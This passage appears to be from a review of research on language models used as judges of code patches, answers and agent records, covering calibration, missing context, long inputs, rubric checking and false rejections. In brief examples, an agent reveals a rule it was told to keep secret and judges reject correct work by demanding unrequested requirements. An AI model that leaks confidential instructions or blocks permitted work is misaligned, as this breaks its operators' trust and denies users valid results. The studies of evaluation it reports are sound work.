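The new prompt did more than make the judge stricter. With the original prompt and a tuned pass mark, the judge caught slightly more failures but also rejected four times as many good patches. Even the best possible pass mark, chosen using the test answers, gave a pi of only 0.42.

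A second version of the judge gave a plain pass or fail. Calibration raised its catch rate from 38% to 73% and its pi from 0.46 to 0.54, but it also rejected more good patches. With only 13 failures in the test set, one patch changes the catch rate by almost 8 points, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The first version's improvement in pi was statistically significant in all three repeat runs.

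### Without the reference patch

Shahidi and colleagues then removed the reference patch. With the original prompt, the judge passed all 85 validation tasks, for a pi of −0.08. After calibration, it caught 5 of the 13 failures, and pi rose to only 0.35.

This figure isn't cleanly comparable with the 0.60, because the two come from different sets of tasks and the second judge was also trained on fewer failures. Shahidi and colleagues had added a "teacher", a language model that is given the judge's input and the outcome. The teacher explains each outcome from the judge's input alone or, if it can't, abstains, and the system drops that patch from the training data. Here the teacher abstained on most of the training failures.

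The teacher's results on the validation tasks are better evidence that something was missing from the view. It could explain every pass but only one of the 13 failures. The reason it gave for each of the other 12 was that the patch looked correct and only the hidden tests showed the failure.

Some of these failures may still have been predictable. The judge caught five of them, so it caught at least four that the teacher couldn't explain. A pi of 0.35 implies that it also rejected about five good patches, so about half of the patches it rejected were bad, compared with 15% of all patches. It may have picked up on clues such as the difficulty of the task, or it may have been lucky, since its prompt was chosen using the same 85 tasks. Its raw accuracy was about 85%, which it could also have reached by passing every patch.

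Shahidi and colleagues also checked whether people could spot the failures. Two teams of engineers each reviewed 56 tasks, 36 of them failures, spending about five minutes per task. They saw only the title, summary and patch, and could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "undecidable".

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the teacher couldn't explain, missed | 23 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Failures the teacher could explain, missed | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
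| Good patches called correct | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The engineers called 54% of the failures correct and 36% undecidable. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the judge's inputs do not contain enough information to detect these failures.

The second row of the table makes that conclusion less certain. The teacher had pointed to specific defects in those 11 patches, and four of the five claims that could be checked mechanically were right. So some defects were visible, yet both teams missed nearly all of them. Five minutes may be too short to find a subtle bug, and the teacher had the advantage of knowing there was one. The review shows that these failures are very hard to spot from the patch alone, but not which of them leave no trace in it.

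### Patches abandoned for other reasons

Most code changes at a company like Meta have no hidden tests, but somebody eventually merges or abandons them. Shahidi and colleagues used these decisions as labels for patches that an agent wrote to make programs run faster. They gave the teacher 512 of these patches, each with its title, summary, test plan and outcome.

The teacher abstained on 5.5% of merged patches, 32% of patches abandoned as drafts, and 60% of patches abandoned after code review. The team that runs the agent discards many drafts before a reviewer sees them. When the teacher could explain why a patch had been abandoned, it cited problems such as a speed gain too small to distinguish from noise, or a summary that contradicted its own measurements. It described other abandoned patches as clean changes with no visible defect.

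Reviewers' comments partly support the teacher's decisions. Among the patches abandoned after review with a stated reason, reviewers named a problem visible in the patch for 13 of the 19 that the teacher could explain, but for only 14 of the 38 on which it abstained. In the other cases, no judge could learn the reason from the code, because the patch was a duplicate, newer work had replaced it, or an automatic clean-up program had closed it for inactivity.

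Still, the 14 cases show that the teacher sometimes abstained when a reviewer had found a visible fault. A team can use the teacher's abstention rate as a sign that the judge needs more information, but shouldn't use it to measure how many outcomes are unexplainable.

Shahidi and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random to test whether the teacher removes wrong ones. Among 185 of the agent's patches, the teacher set aside 13 of the 24 merged patches that now carried the label "abandoned", but only 16 of the 73 that people really had abandoned. The share of wrong labels fell from 24.9% to 20.4%.

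On the tasks with hidden tests, the share fell further, from 25.2% to 14.0%. But a rule that dropped every failure would have worked as well, because the teacher set aside 20 of the 27 real failures along with 19 of the 21 false ones. It also kept most of the bad patches with a false "pass" label in both sets (19 of 22 and 10 of 11). The researchers had designed it to protect good patches, and a bad patch that looks fine shows no sign that its label is wrong.

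### A judge that improved on new patches and got worse on old ones

The optimisation agent already had a judge, whose prompt the researchers had tuned on patches from an earlier version of the agent's workflow. They recalibrated the judge on 125 newer patches, of which the teacher set aside 19. The table shows the results before and after recalibration.

| Patches | Scott's pi | Merged patches passed | Abandoned patches failed |
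|---|---|---|---|
| 17 current patches, not used in calibration | 0.16 → 0.51 | 6 → 8 of 8 | 4 → 5 of 9 |
| 43 current patches, including 26 used to choose the prompt | 0.07 → 0.38 | 12 → 18 of 20 | 11 → 12 of 23 |
| 16 older patches | 0.50 → −0.02 | 6 → 5 of 8 | 6 → 3 of 8 |

The samples are very small. On the 17 independent patches, the rise from 0.16 to 0.51 comes from a net change of three verdicts, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.00 to 0.74. The fall on the older patches comes from four verdicts.

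The type of work also differed, with three optimisation workflows producing 12 of the 16 older patches but only 3 of the 17 current ones. The best verdict for a given view x depends on P(y = pass | x), the share of patches with that view that pass, and this share can change when the agent changes. A feature that used to indicate a bad patch may be harmless in a newer agent's patches. Shahidi and colleagues therefore advise recalibrating whenever the agent or its workflow changes.

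Recalibration improved the judge almost entirely by making it pass more good patches. It still passed about half of the patches that people later abandoned. Missing information is a likely reason, since many abandonments had nothing to do with the code, but the teacher's bias toward keeping "pass" labels may also have contributed. The judge was still useful to Meta's team, which wanted to publish fewer bad patches without losing good ones, because it now passed 90% of the patches that were later merged.

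### Functions that need no outside context

An earlier study, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), appears to point the other way. In it, eight language models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. Each judge saw a description of what the function should do, its signature (its name, inputs and, in Java, output type) and the code. The reference labels came from tests. The researchers first removed problems with unreliable tests, including 27 whose tests could be passed by a function that did nothing useful.

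GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, but its kappa was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted half of the wrong Java functions and rejected more than half of the correct Python ones.

Crupi and colleagues tested whether the judges did badly because they weren't shown the surrounding code. A function may call a helper from another library, and a judge that isn't shown the helper may treat it as nonexistent. They repeated the analysis with only the 80 Java and 58 Python functions that had no external dependencies, and the findings didn't change. They concluded that missing context was not a major factor in how well the judges performed.

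The test doesn't fully support that claim, because the researchers selected functions that judges could grade with less context rather than giving any judge more. It shows that these judges also do badly when they can see the relevant code, but not whether seeing the helpers would have improved their verdicts on the other functions.

Their review of the errors suggests that it could have. They examined 15 wrongly accepted functions for each model and attributed 37% of the errors to bugs that the judge missed. Another 32% came from missing context, because the judge wasn't told that the function had to use particular objects from the project. Ambiguous descriptions accounted for 27%. These shares cover all eight models, most of them much weaker than GPT-4-turbo, so they may not hold for a better judge.

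Wrong rejections mostly had different causes. In a third of those the researchers examined, the model flagged statements that weren't in the code or reported something missing when it was there. More context about the project would do little to prevent such mistakes.

GPT-4-turbo could often find bugs that were visible in the code. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and planted a small bug in each. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered functions, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. But some of this came from a general tendency to reject. When the researchers rewrote the same functions without changing their behavior, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% in Java and 36% in Python.

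A judge can err because it cannot see enough to grade correctly or because it misjudges what it can see, and the two studies are about different kinds of error. Crupi and colleagues mostly found the second kind, in older models that misread short functions even when they could see all they needed. Shahidi and colleagues used a much more capable judge on patches to a large codebase and found many failures that neither the teacher nor the engineers could identify from the patch.

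The missing context also differed between the studies. For Crupi and colleagues, it was the code that a function depends on, which a judge with access to the project could open. In the Meta study, it was the reference patch, which is closer to an answer key. A team judging a new change won't have one, because nobody has written the accepted solution yet. The drop in performance without the patch is therefore good evidence that a capable judge can lack information it needs, but it doesn't show how much a judge would gain from a project's documentation or neighbouring files.

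## When the evidence is supplied but hard to find and weigh

A judge with all the information it needs can still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose the prompt contains the shop's complete terms of sale. To grade the chatbot's promise of 30 days to return the shoes, the judge has to find the clause on returns, and perhaps another that excludes sale items, then decide whether those clauses cover this customer's shoes. If it is comparing two replies, one may give the right deadline but omit the postage cost, while the other covers everything but gets the deadline wrong. The judge has to decide which fault is worse, and its verdict shouldn't depend on which reply it read first.

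### Choosing between two responses to a text

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, introduced ContextualJudgeBench to test judges on this kind of comparison. It has 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, each with the source text that the responses should rely on. The judge picks the better response by going through four criteria in a fixed order:

1. Justified refusal: a response should decline to answer if the text doesn't contain the answer, and only then.
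2. Faithfulness: if both responses answer, the better one is the one whose claims the text supports.
3. Completeness: if both are equally faithful, the better one covers more of what the user asked for.
4. Conciseness: if both are equally complete, the better one has less unnecessary material.

One question asks how much lower the largest lake in New Hampshire lies than Lake Kanasatka. The text gives the lakes' locations but not their elevations. One response explains this and declines to answer. The other also mentions that the elevations are missing, but estimates them at 504 and 510 feet and answers "approximately 6 vertical feet". Those figures may be correct, but the text doesn't support them, so the refusal is the better response under this order.

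Another team might prefer an informed estimate with a warning, so the order of criteria is also part of the context. Xu and colleagues include that order in the judge's prompt.

Each pair was designed to test one criterion. Some pairs use existing human ratings of each property. For others, a language model wrote one of the responses with a specific flaw, such as a missing key detail or unnecessary quotations.

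### Consistent accuracy

Each judge saw every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs for which the judge picked the better response both times. A judge that guessed at random would score 25% (½ × ½), and one that always picked the first response would score 0%.

Xu and colleagues tested 20 models, including 11 trained specifically as judges. The best, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, had a consistent accuracy of 55.3%. The table shows its consistent accuracy when the prompt included the full order of criteria and when it included only the criterion that decides the pair.

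| What decides the pair | Full order in the prompt | Only the deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, when the text has the answer | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Refusal, when the text lacks the answer | 48.4% | 47.2% |
| Faithfulness of answers | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Faithfulness of summaries | 59.2% | 61.2% |
| Completeness of answers | 48.4% | 50.0% |
| Completeness of summaries | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Conciseness of answers | 15.3% | 64.3% |
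| Conciseness of summaries | 27.0% | 37.3% |
| Average | 55.3% | 63.1% |

A judge can score low because it changes its verdict between runs or because it gives the wrong verdict both times. With the full order in the prompt, o1 was right in both runs on 55.3% of pairs, changed its verdict on 13.0%, and was wrong both times on 31.7%. Xu and colleagues conclude that judges in these settings are inconsistent rather than consistently wrong. That is true of OffsetBias, a smaller judge that changed its verdict on about 40% of pairs and was wrong both times on 27%, but not of o1.

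Based on the same figures, o1's average accuracy on a single run is 61.8%, where guessing would give 50%. This is more comparable with results from studies that show each pair once.

### Finding the relevant passages

Accuracy generally fell as the source texts got longer, and it fell more as the responses got longer. The source texts averaged about 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process text), and the longest had more than 11,000.

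Summaries came with longer texts than most answers did, but checking a summary is also a different task. On faithfulness, o1 scored 25 points lower on summaries, where the supplied texts averaged 1,754 tokens, than on answers, where they averaged 414. Yet it scored 96.0% on refusals to answerable questions, where the texts averaged 1,444 tokens. To judge such a refusal, it only has to find one passage that answers the question, while checking a summary requires finding support for every claim.

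The effect of response length is also hard to separate from that of the task. The longest responses were in the conciseness pairs, where the worse response averaged 281 tokens and the better one 116. Judges did badly on those pairs for reasons that have little to do with reading long texts.

Newer models still have trouble with long inputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested several judges on LongRewardBench, a set of 243 judging tasks with inputs mostly between about 4,000 and 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 with reasoning was right on 82.7% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 on 71.8%. Both scored above 93% on JudgeBench, where the judge has no long document to search.

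Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored 73.0% on LongRewardBench, about the same as Opus 5.5, although it trailed Opus 5.5 by almost 25 points on JudgeBench. A model that can work out difficult answers evidently isn't guaranteed to judge long inputs well.

Accuracy didn't fall steadily as inputs got longer. Opus 5.5 scored 79.7% on the shortest inputs, 64.6% at around 16,000 tokens and 73.2% at around 32,000. Each group had only 41 to 59 tasks, so the ups and downs may be due to chance. The results are better evidence that judges find long inputs hard than that accuracy drops at any particular length.

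Judges may do better by searching a long text than by reading it all in one pass. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (2026) found that leading judges struggled to notice subtle reasoning errors in long medical, legal and academic texts. A judge trained to search over several turns did consistently better than judges that gave a verdict in a single turn.

### Linking the passages to the response

After finding the right passage, a judge has to compare it with the response's claims. One question in ContextualJudgeBench is who has the first pick of new players in this year's NBA basketball draft. The supplied text is about the 2015 draft, in which the Minnesota Timberwolves had the first pick. Both responses get this right, but one adds that the Los Angeles Lakers had the second pick and that this gave them the first pick in 2018. A judge that stops after confirming the Timberwolves' pick will miss the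 unsupported claim.

MiniCheck-7B, a small model built to detect claims that a text doesn't support, did better than o1 at judging the faithfulness of summaries, scoring 70.4% against 59.2%. It was slightly behind o1 on the faithfulness of answers, at 83.2%. MiniCheck had an advantage because it scored each response separately, so swapping their order couldn't change its verdict.

Refusals show that a judge can appear to use the text while mostly following a preference. With the full order of criteria, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly on 28.0% of the pairs where the text had the answer and 43.2% of those where it didn't. When Xu and colleagues told the judges to consider only whether a refusal was justified, the same model's scores became 0% and 93.6%. A judge that always picked the refusal would score 0% and 100%, so Llama was hardly checking whether the text contained an answer.

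Atla-Selene, an 8B judge, reversed its preference in the same way, going from 74.4% to 8.4% on answerable questions and from 26.4% to 88.4% on unanswerable ones. Testing either judge only on unanswerable questions would have made the new prompt look very successful.

Training Llama 3.1 70B to judge strengthened the opposite preference, for answers over refusals. The resulting model, SFRJudge-70B, scored 87.6% on answerable questions, up from 59.6% for the original model, but its score on unanswerable ones fell from 48.0% to 32.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few correct refusals, so the judge learned to expect a good response to answer the question.

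### Deciding which criterion comes first

When judging the conciseness of answers, o1 scored 15.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have chosen the longer answer fairly consistently.

One possible reason is a general bias toward long answers. Another is that o1 treated the extra material as making an answer more complete, and completeness comes before conciseness in the order of criteria. When Xu and colleagues made conciseness the only criterion, o1's score rose to 64.3%. It could often identify the more concise answer, but with the full order it had first failed to rate the two answers as equally complete.

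The distinction can be subtle. When a user asked who wrote the song "If I Could Only Win Your Love", both answers named the Louvin Brothers and mentioned Emmylou Harris's later hit version, which the user hadn't asked about. The worse answer also gave the release date, the album and the chart positions, which the user hadn't asked for either.

When the prompt named the deciding criterion, about 95% of o1's total improvement came from the conciseness pairs. Its score on the other six groups of pairs changed by 2 points or less. Across all 20 models, average consistent accuracy rose only from about 40% to 46%. Judges therefore made some errors by choosing the wrong criterion, but most errors remained even when the prompt gave them the right one.

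Xu and colleagues also tried a more detailed procedure, in which the judges decided separately whether each response was faithful before comparing them, but it barely changed the results.

Some verdicts were also right for the wrong reason. For example, a judge might choose the shorter of two faithful answers because it believed the longer one contained an error. For six models that explain their decisions, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the explanation for each correct verdict relied on the intended criterion. Counting only the verdicts that passed this check lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. The explanations usually relied on the right criterion for refusals and faithfulness, but often didn't for completeness and conciseness.

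The 20-point figure depends on another model-based judge, and a written explanation may not match what produced the verdict. Still, the finding matters for teams that show a judge's explanations to users or developers, because someone who reads that an answer lost over a factual error may look for an error that doesn't exist.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

The 55.3% score comes from a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so it is a poor guide to what current judges can do. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested newer open models on ContextualJudgeBench and found that most scored only slightly above chance. It measured ordinary pairwise accuracy, for which chance is 50%, so its scores can't be compared directly with consistent accuracy.

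Many of these models favoured the shorter response, whereas judges in the 2025 study favoured the longer one. The scoring method may explain the difference. The researchers compared how probable each open model found the two responses, instead of having it write a verdict. A longer text usually has a lower total probability because every extra word reduces it. Unless the scores were adjusted for length, shorter responses would have an advantage whatever their quality.

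The models also tended to prefer an attempted answer to a justified refusal, as o1 had. Training on pairs of better and worse responses improved most categories, and a trained version of Ministral 8B did best overall. *Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning* reports that such training improved judging by up to 25.5 percentage points over general-purpose judges. Part of the improvement may come from learning the benchmark's order of criteria, since the training data included pairs from ContextualJudgeBench. That part would be less useful to a team that ranks the criteria differently.

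These results come from small models, so they don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do. Subramanian's results suggest that the leading models would do better than o1 but still make a fair number of mistakes.

### Checking one requirement at a time

A judge that checks one criterion at a time doesn't have to choose between criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* using RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 criteria that people had labelled as satisfied or not satisfied.

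Of these, 1,615 concern research reports that averaged about 7,100 tokens. The other 843 concern the records of coding agents, which averaged about 49,400 tokens and had up to 180 turns. A record contains the agent's messages, the commands it ran and the results, so the evidence for a single criterion can be scattered throughout it.

In a simplified example, a coding agent is told not to reveal passwords or access keys, and not to mention this rule to the user. When the user asks for a key, the agent refuses and explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge has to decide whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions. It passes the agent because the agent didn't reveal the key, but the correct verdict is a fail because the agent revealed the rule.

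Eighteen models, all but one with reasoning turned on, judged the criteria. The tables give balanced accuracy for four of the best judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied criteria. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
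| Format | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Numbers | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| Logic | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| Facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Overall | 94.7 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

| Coding records | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 82.7 |
| Planning | 83.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 | 81.4 |
| Tools | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 | 85.8 |
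| Rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| Overall | 86.5 | 89.4 | 85.0 | 84.3 |

For research reports, format was generally easiest for judges to check, while logic and facts were harder. The judge saw the question and the finished report but not the report's sources, so a criterion about facts tested whether the report contained a required fact. This is easier than checking the report's claims against its sources.

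Peng and colleagues identify tools and rules as the main bottlenecks in judging coding records. That is true of many weaker judges, such as Qwen3.5 35B, which scored 61.4 on tools, but the four best judges shared no weak category. Rules were the best category for both Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. This category includes instructions from project files, so a strong judge can check a local rule fairly well once someone has written it as a criterion.

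Small differences between categories mean little. Only 145 of the 843 coding criteria were unsatisfied, and about 11% of all the coding criteria concerned tools. If the unsatisfied criteria were spread evenly, roughly 16 would concern tools, and a judge that misgraded one more of those would score 3 points lower on tools.

### Too little evidence, or too many demands

Peng and colleagues compared the judges' explanations with human ones and found two main types of error. In partial satisfaction, the judge accepts incomplete evidence as if it met the whole criterion, which leads to false acceptances. In requirement expansion, the judge demands something the criterion doesn't mention, which leads to false rejections.

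One criterion required a table row about a study to include the study's title, the F-test (a statistical test) and the topic of industry diversification. Qwen3.5 27B found the right row and passed it even though the required items were missing. The row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion, which was enough relevant detail to make it look complete.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar mistake when judging a report that should have used only information from 2019 to 2023. The report gave that range as its scope, and the judge accepted the claim but missed older evidence in the text. GPT-5.4 passed an agent that should have combined similar tests into parameterized ones (single tests that run with several inputs), even though some of the tests still repeated one another and only others were parameterized.

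Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the judge, made the opposite error. A report described filters on GitHub, a website for sharing code, that block suggestions matching public code. Claude failed the report because it didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard, although the description passed according to the human label.

Sometimes the right verdict depends on how literally to read a rule. One criterion required a coding agent to read a file before editing it, but the agent created a file and then edited it without reading it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the agent on the ground that the agent had just written the file and so didn't need to read it. That is sensible if the rule is meant to prevent blind edits, but the human label was a fail. The agent's `assertTrue` in Django raises the same problem, because the patch breaks a rule without doing any harm.

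A reference answer can also make a judge too strict. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a benchmark of agents that call software tools, showing judges the correct answer lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with the reference labels by 1.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes this to over-anchoring, in which a judge relies too heavily on the answer it was shown and may reject a valid alternative. Structured criteria raised agreement by up to 6.5 points, though not for every combination of judge and agent.

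Judges also differed in strictness, and which ones were strict depended on the task. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one. A team that wants to avoid false acceptances therefore can't assume that a judge that is strict on one kind of work will be strict on another.

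### Different judges, different errors

On average, the sets of criteria that the three models got wrong overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding records. Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on the judge than on how hard the criterion is.

The overlap is still larger than chance would produce. Suppose overlap means the errors two judges share, as a proportion of all the criteria that either got wrong. If each judge has an error rate e and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is

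e² / (2e − e²) = e / (2 − e)

With an error rate of 10%, this is about 5%. The observed overlap is several times higher, so some criteria seem to be hard for all three judges, even if most errors are particular to one judge.

Majority voting by a panel of different judges has helped little in other studies, although the low overlap here suggests it could correct many individual errors. Peng and colleagues didn't test it. On ContextualJudgeBench, panels of three judges rarely beat their best member. The judges' agreement with one another was low, with alphas barely above 0.2 even on the best group of pairs, so two weak judges often outvoted a better one. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *SLMJURY* that panels of three small models raised accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points when checking answers against a reference, and that letting the models debate lowered it. Those panels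 used small or older judges, so a panel of the best RuVerBench judges might do better.

### Several criteria in one prompt

Checking every criterion separately is expensive because the judge has to read the same record each time. Teams can save money by batching several criteria into one prompt. Peng and colleagues tried this with six models on a fifth of the benchmark.

For research reports, the effect was small and mixed, with scores changing by between −1.9 and +0.8 points at four criteria per prompt. For coding records, every model lost points with four or five criteria, and the losses were often very large. GLM-5.1 lost 5 points with two criteria and 35 with five. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 with two and 31 with four. Kimi scored 84.3 on the full set of coding criteria, so a 31-point loss would leave it close to the 50 expected from guessing.

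The exact losses are uncertain because the test set was small. It held a fifth of the coding criteria, about 169, of which only about 29 were unsatisfied. Some categories may have had just three or four unsatisfied criteria, so a single extra error could have changed the overall score by about 3 points. One model scored 6.6 points higher with three criteria per prompt than with one, though it lost points with two, four and five. But the overall decline is too large and widespread to be due to chance.

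This is probably because each criterion requires a separate search. A 7,000-token report is short enough for a judge to look for several things in one reading. In a 49,000-token record, one criterion may require checking every command and another every edit, and the judge has to keep the results for each criterion separate.

The same small sample makes the effect of prompt wording hard to measure. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5 27B's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A stricter prompt may not produce more accurate verdicts, even if it reduces false acceptances.

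### Repeated votes

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict gave smaller improvements. On research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points. On coding records, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.3 points with three votes and 4.3 with five, while Seed 2.0 Pro gained less than a point. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

If a judge is right about a criterion with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, a majority of k votes is right with probability

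P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than k/2

where k is odd and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k votes. If p is 0.6, three votes are right 65% of the time and nine votes 73%. If p is 0.4, the figures are 35% and 27%. Voting makes a judge more accurate on criteria it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong.

GPT-OSS-120B usually misjudged 19.8% of the criteria in the coding records. Its accuracy on these criteria fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 2.4% with seven. Its overall score was 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine.

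On ContextualJudgeBench, ten votes per judge also made little difference.

### How close the best judges come to people

Peng and colleagues had two groups of people, one hired and one internal, label every criterion, and then rechecked all the disagreements to settle the final labels. Against those labels, the two groups averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding records, while the best model judges reached 94.7 and 89.4.

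The coding average combines two groups with very different scores. The hired group, who were chosen through a trial and knew Python and Linux, scored 94.8, while the internal group scored 86.2. GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group but clearly worse than the hired group, so how it compares with people depends on whom a team can hire.

The scoring also favors the human groups. When both groups gave the same label, it became the final one, so neither could lose points for an error they shared. They disagreed on 9.6% of the criteria, and exactly one group was counted as right each time, so their average raw accuracy had to be about 95%, however many errors they shared. A model judge that avoided one of those shared errors would have lost points for it. The best judges may therefore be slightly closer to people than the scores suggest.

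Before collecting labels, Peng and colleagues made grading easier by removing criteria that were subjective, combined several independent conditions or depended on missing information. One discarded criterion required the most up-to-date information without giving a date or source. About 6% of the original criteria were ambiguous or impossible to verify, even though the benchmark writers had tried to make them checkable. The share would probably be much higher among a maintainer's unwritten objections.

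The best model judges come close to trained human raters when the criteria are clear and the prompt contains all the evidence. In those cases, though, people had already decided what to check and put it into words.

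## When the judge applies general standards instead of local ones

A judge may have a requirement in its prompt and still grade by what usually counts as good work. Requirement expansion in RuVerBench, where judges demanded things a criterion didn't mention, can be one form of this error.

Suppose the task is to write a function that averages a list of numbers, and the instructions state that the list is never empty. Handling empty lists is usually sensible, but a judge that fails the function for not doing so has made a false rejection. Applying general standards can also lead to a false acceptance, for example if a judge is given Django's `assertIs` rule but still passes the `assertTrue` patch.

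Ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss this, since general and local standards usually agree. Suppose they agree on 85% of items, the judge makes no other mistakes, and it follows the local rule on a share w of the rest. Its accuracy is then

0.85 + 0.15w

so a judge that ignores local rules completely still scores 85%. To measure w, a researcher has to change the rule, keep the output the same and see whether the verdict changes.

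The evidence is much better for false rejections than for false acceptances. Most of it comes from asking judges whether correct programs meet a written description, though a judge can also reject a correct program for reasons other than applying general standards.

### Correct programs that judges reject

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models more than 700 correct Python programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three benchmarks of short tasks. The models saw each task's description and program, but no tests. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows how many correct HumanEval programs each model rejected.

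| | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 78.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Only GPT-4o showed the very large effect. Its rejection rate also rose by more than 32 points on the other two benchmarks, while the other models' rates rose by at most 5 points.

Jin and Chen also tried two prompts that didn't ask for a fix. One had the model list the requirement's obligations and check each of them. The other had it describe the required behaviour and the program's actual behaviour, then compare the two. In 14 of 18 comparisons, the models accepted more correct programs with these prompts than with the verdict-only prompt. But this study included no buggy programs, so it can't show whether the models had become more accurate or just more lenient.

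Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each correct program with a buggy one and tested five models. On HumanEval, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix raised the share of correct programs it rejected from 26.2% to 73.2% and lowered the share of buggy programs it accepted from 2.4% to zero, so the longer prompt mainly made it stricter. The effect varied between models. Asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation made it more lenient on HumanEval.

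The exact rates are a poor guide to other settings. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 26.2% in the second.

In the second study, Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 false rejections by the judge's stated reason. The main reason was an added requirement in 14.1% of them, a supposed logic error in 48.2% and a supposed boundary error in 13.2%. In another 11.7%, the judge misread the description and concluded that the program did the wrong thing. Complaints about style and speed were rare. Even if all the other reasons, including added requirements, reflected general standards, they would account for only about 27% of the false rejections. The true share could be higher, since a vague complaint about logic may hide an unstated requirement, but in most cases the stated reason was that the code didn't work.

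### When the rejected program really is wrong

The judges were sometimes right. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the second study with six newer models and checked the programs' labels. The released code for verifying MBPP programs never ran the tests, so it had passed every program that loaded, including 252 buggy ones.

One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, the supposedly correct program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A judge that rejected this program would be right, but the benchmark would record a false rejection.

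Farrag excluded programs whose labels didn't match the results of the strongest available tests, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. The resulting set had 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. He then looked for inputs that caused failures in the rejected programs that were labelled correct. The table shows how the false rejection rate changed.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
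|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, after the stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, after the search for failures | 3.7% | 5.9% |

On the tested labels, all six newer models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix, as in the original study. But the increase was only 2.2 points on the most carefully checked labels, compared with 18.8 in the original study. The rejection rates on those carefully checked labels may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched mainly among programs that a judge had rejected and would have missed faults in programs that every judge accepted.

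Under the longest prompt, 135 of the 424 programs labeled "correct" were rejected by at least one judge. Farrag found that 77 of them were defective and another 29 had ambiguous requirements. He found no defect in 23, and the other six kept their existing classification. Wrong labels and unclear requirements therefore account for most of the programs these newer judges rejected, leaving far fewer that the use of general standards could explain.

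In 64 cases, a judge's proposed fix and a Python program labelled correct gave different results on an input that the requirement allowed. The fix's result matched the requirement in 57 of these cases, and the original program's result matched it in two.

Whether some of the defects count as errors also depends on local standards. In 29 programs, the only fault appeared at a numeric limit, such as when a whole number became too large for Java to store. If these programs count as correct, the false rejection rates are 5.0% and 8.7% instead of 3.7% and 5.9%. A payment system may need to handle such numbers while a classroom exercise may not, and it's often unclear from a short task description whether a program must.

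A low rejection rate isn't always a sign of better judgment either. When asked to explain and fix, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 3.8% of the 424 programs labelled correct, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. But 79 of those programs turned out to be defective. Opus rejected about 16 in all, so it must have accepted at least 63 defective ones.

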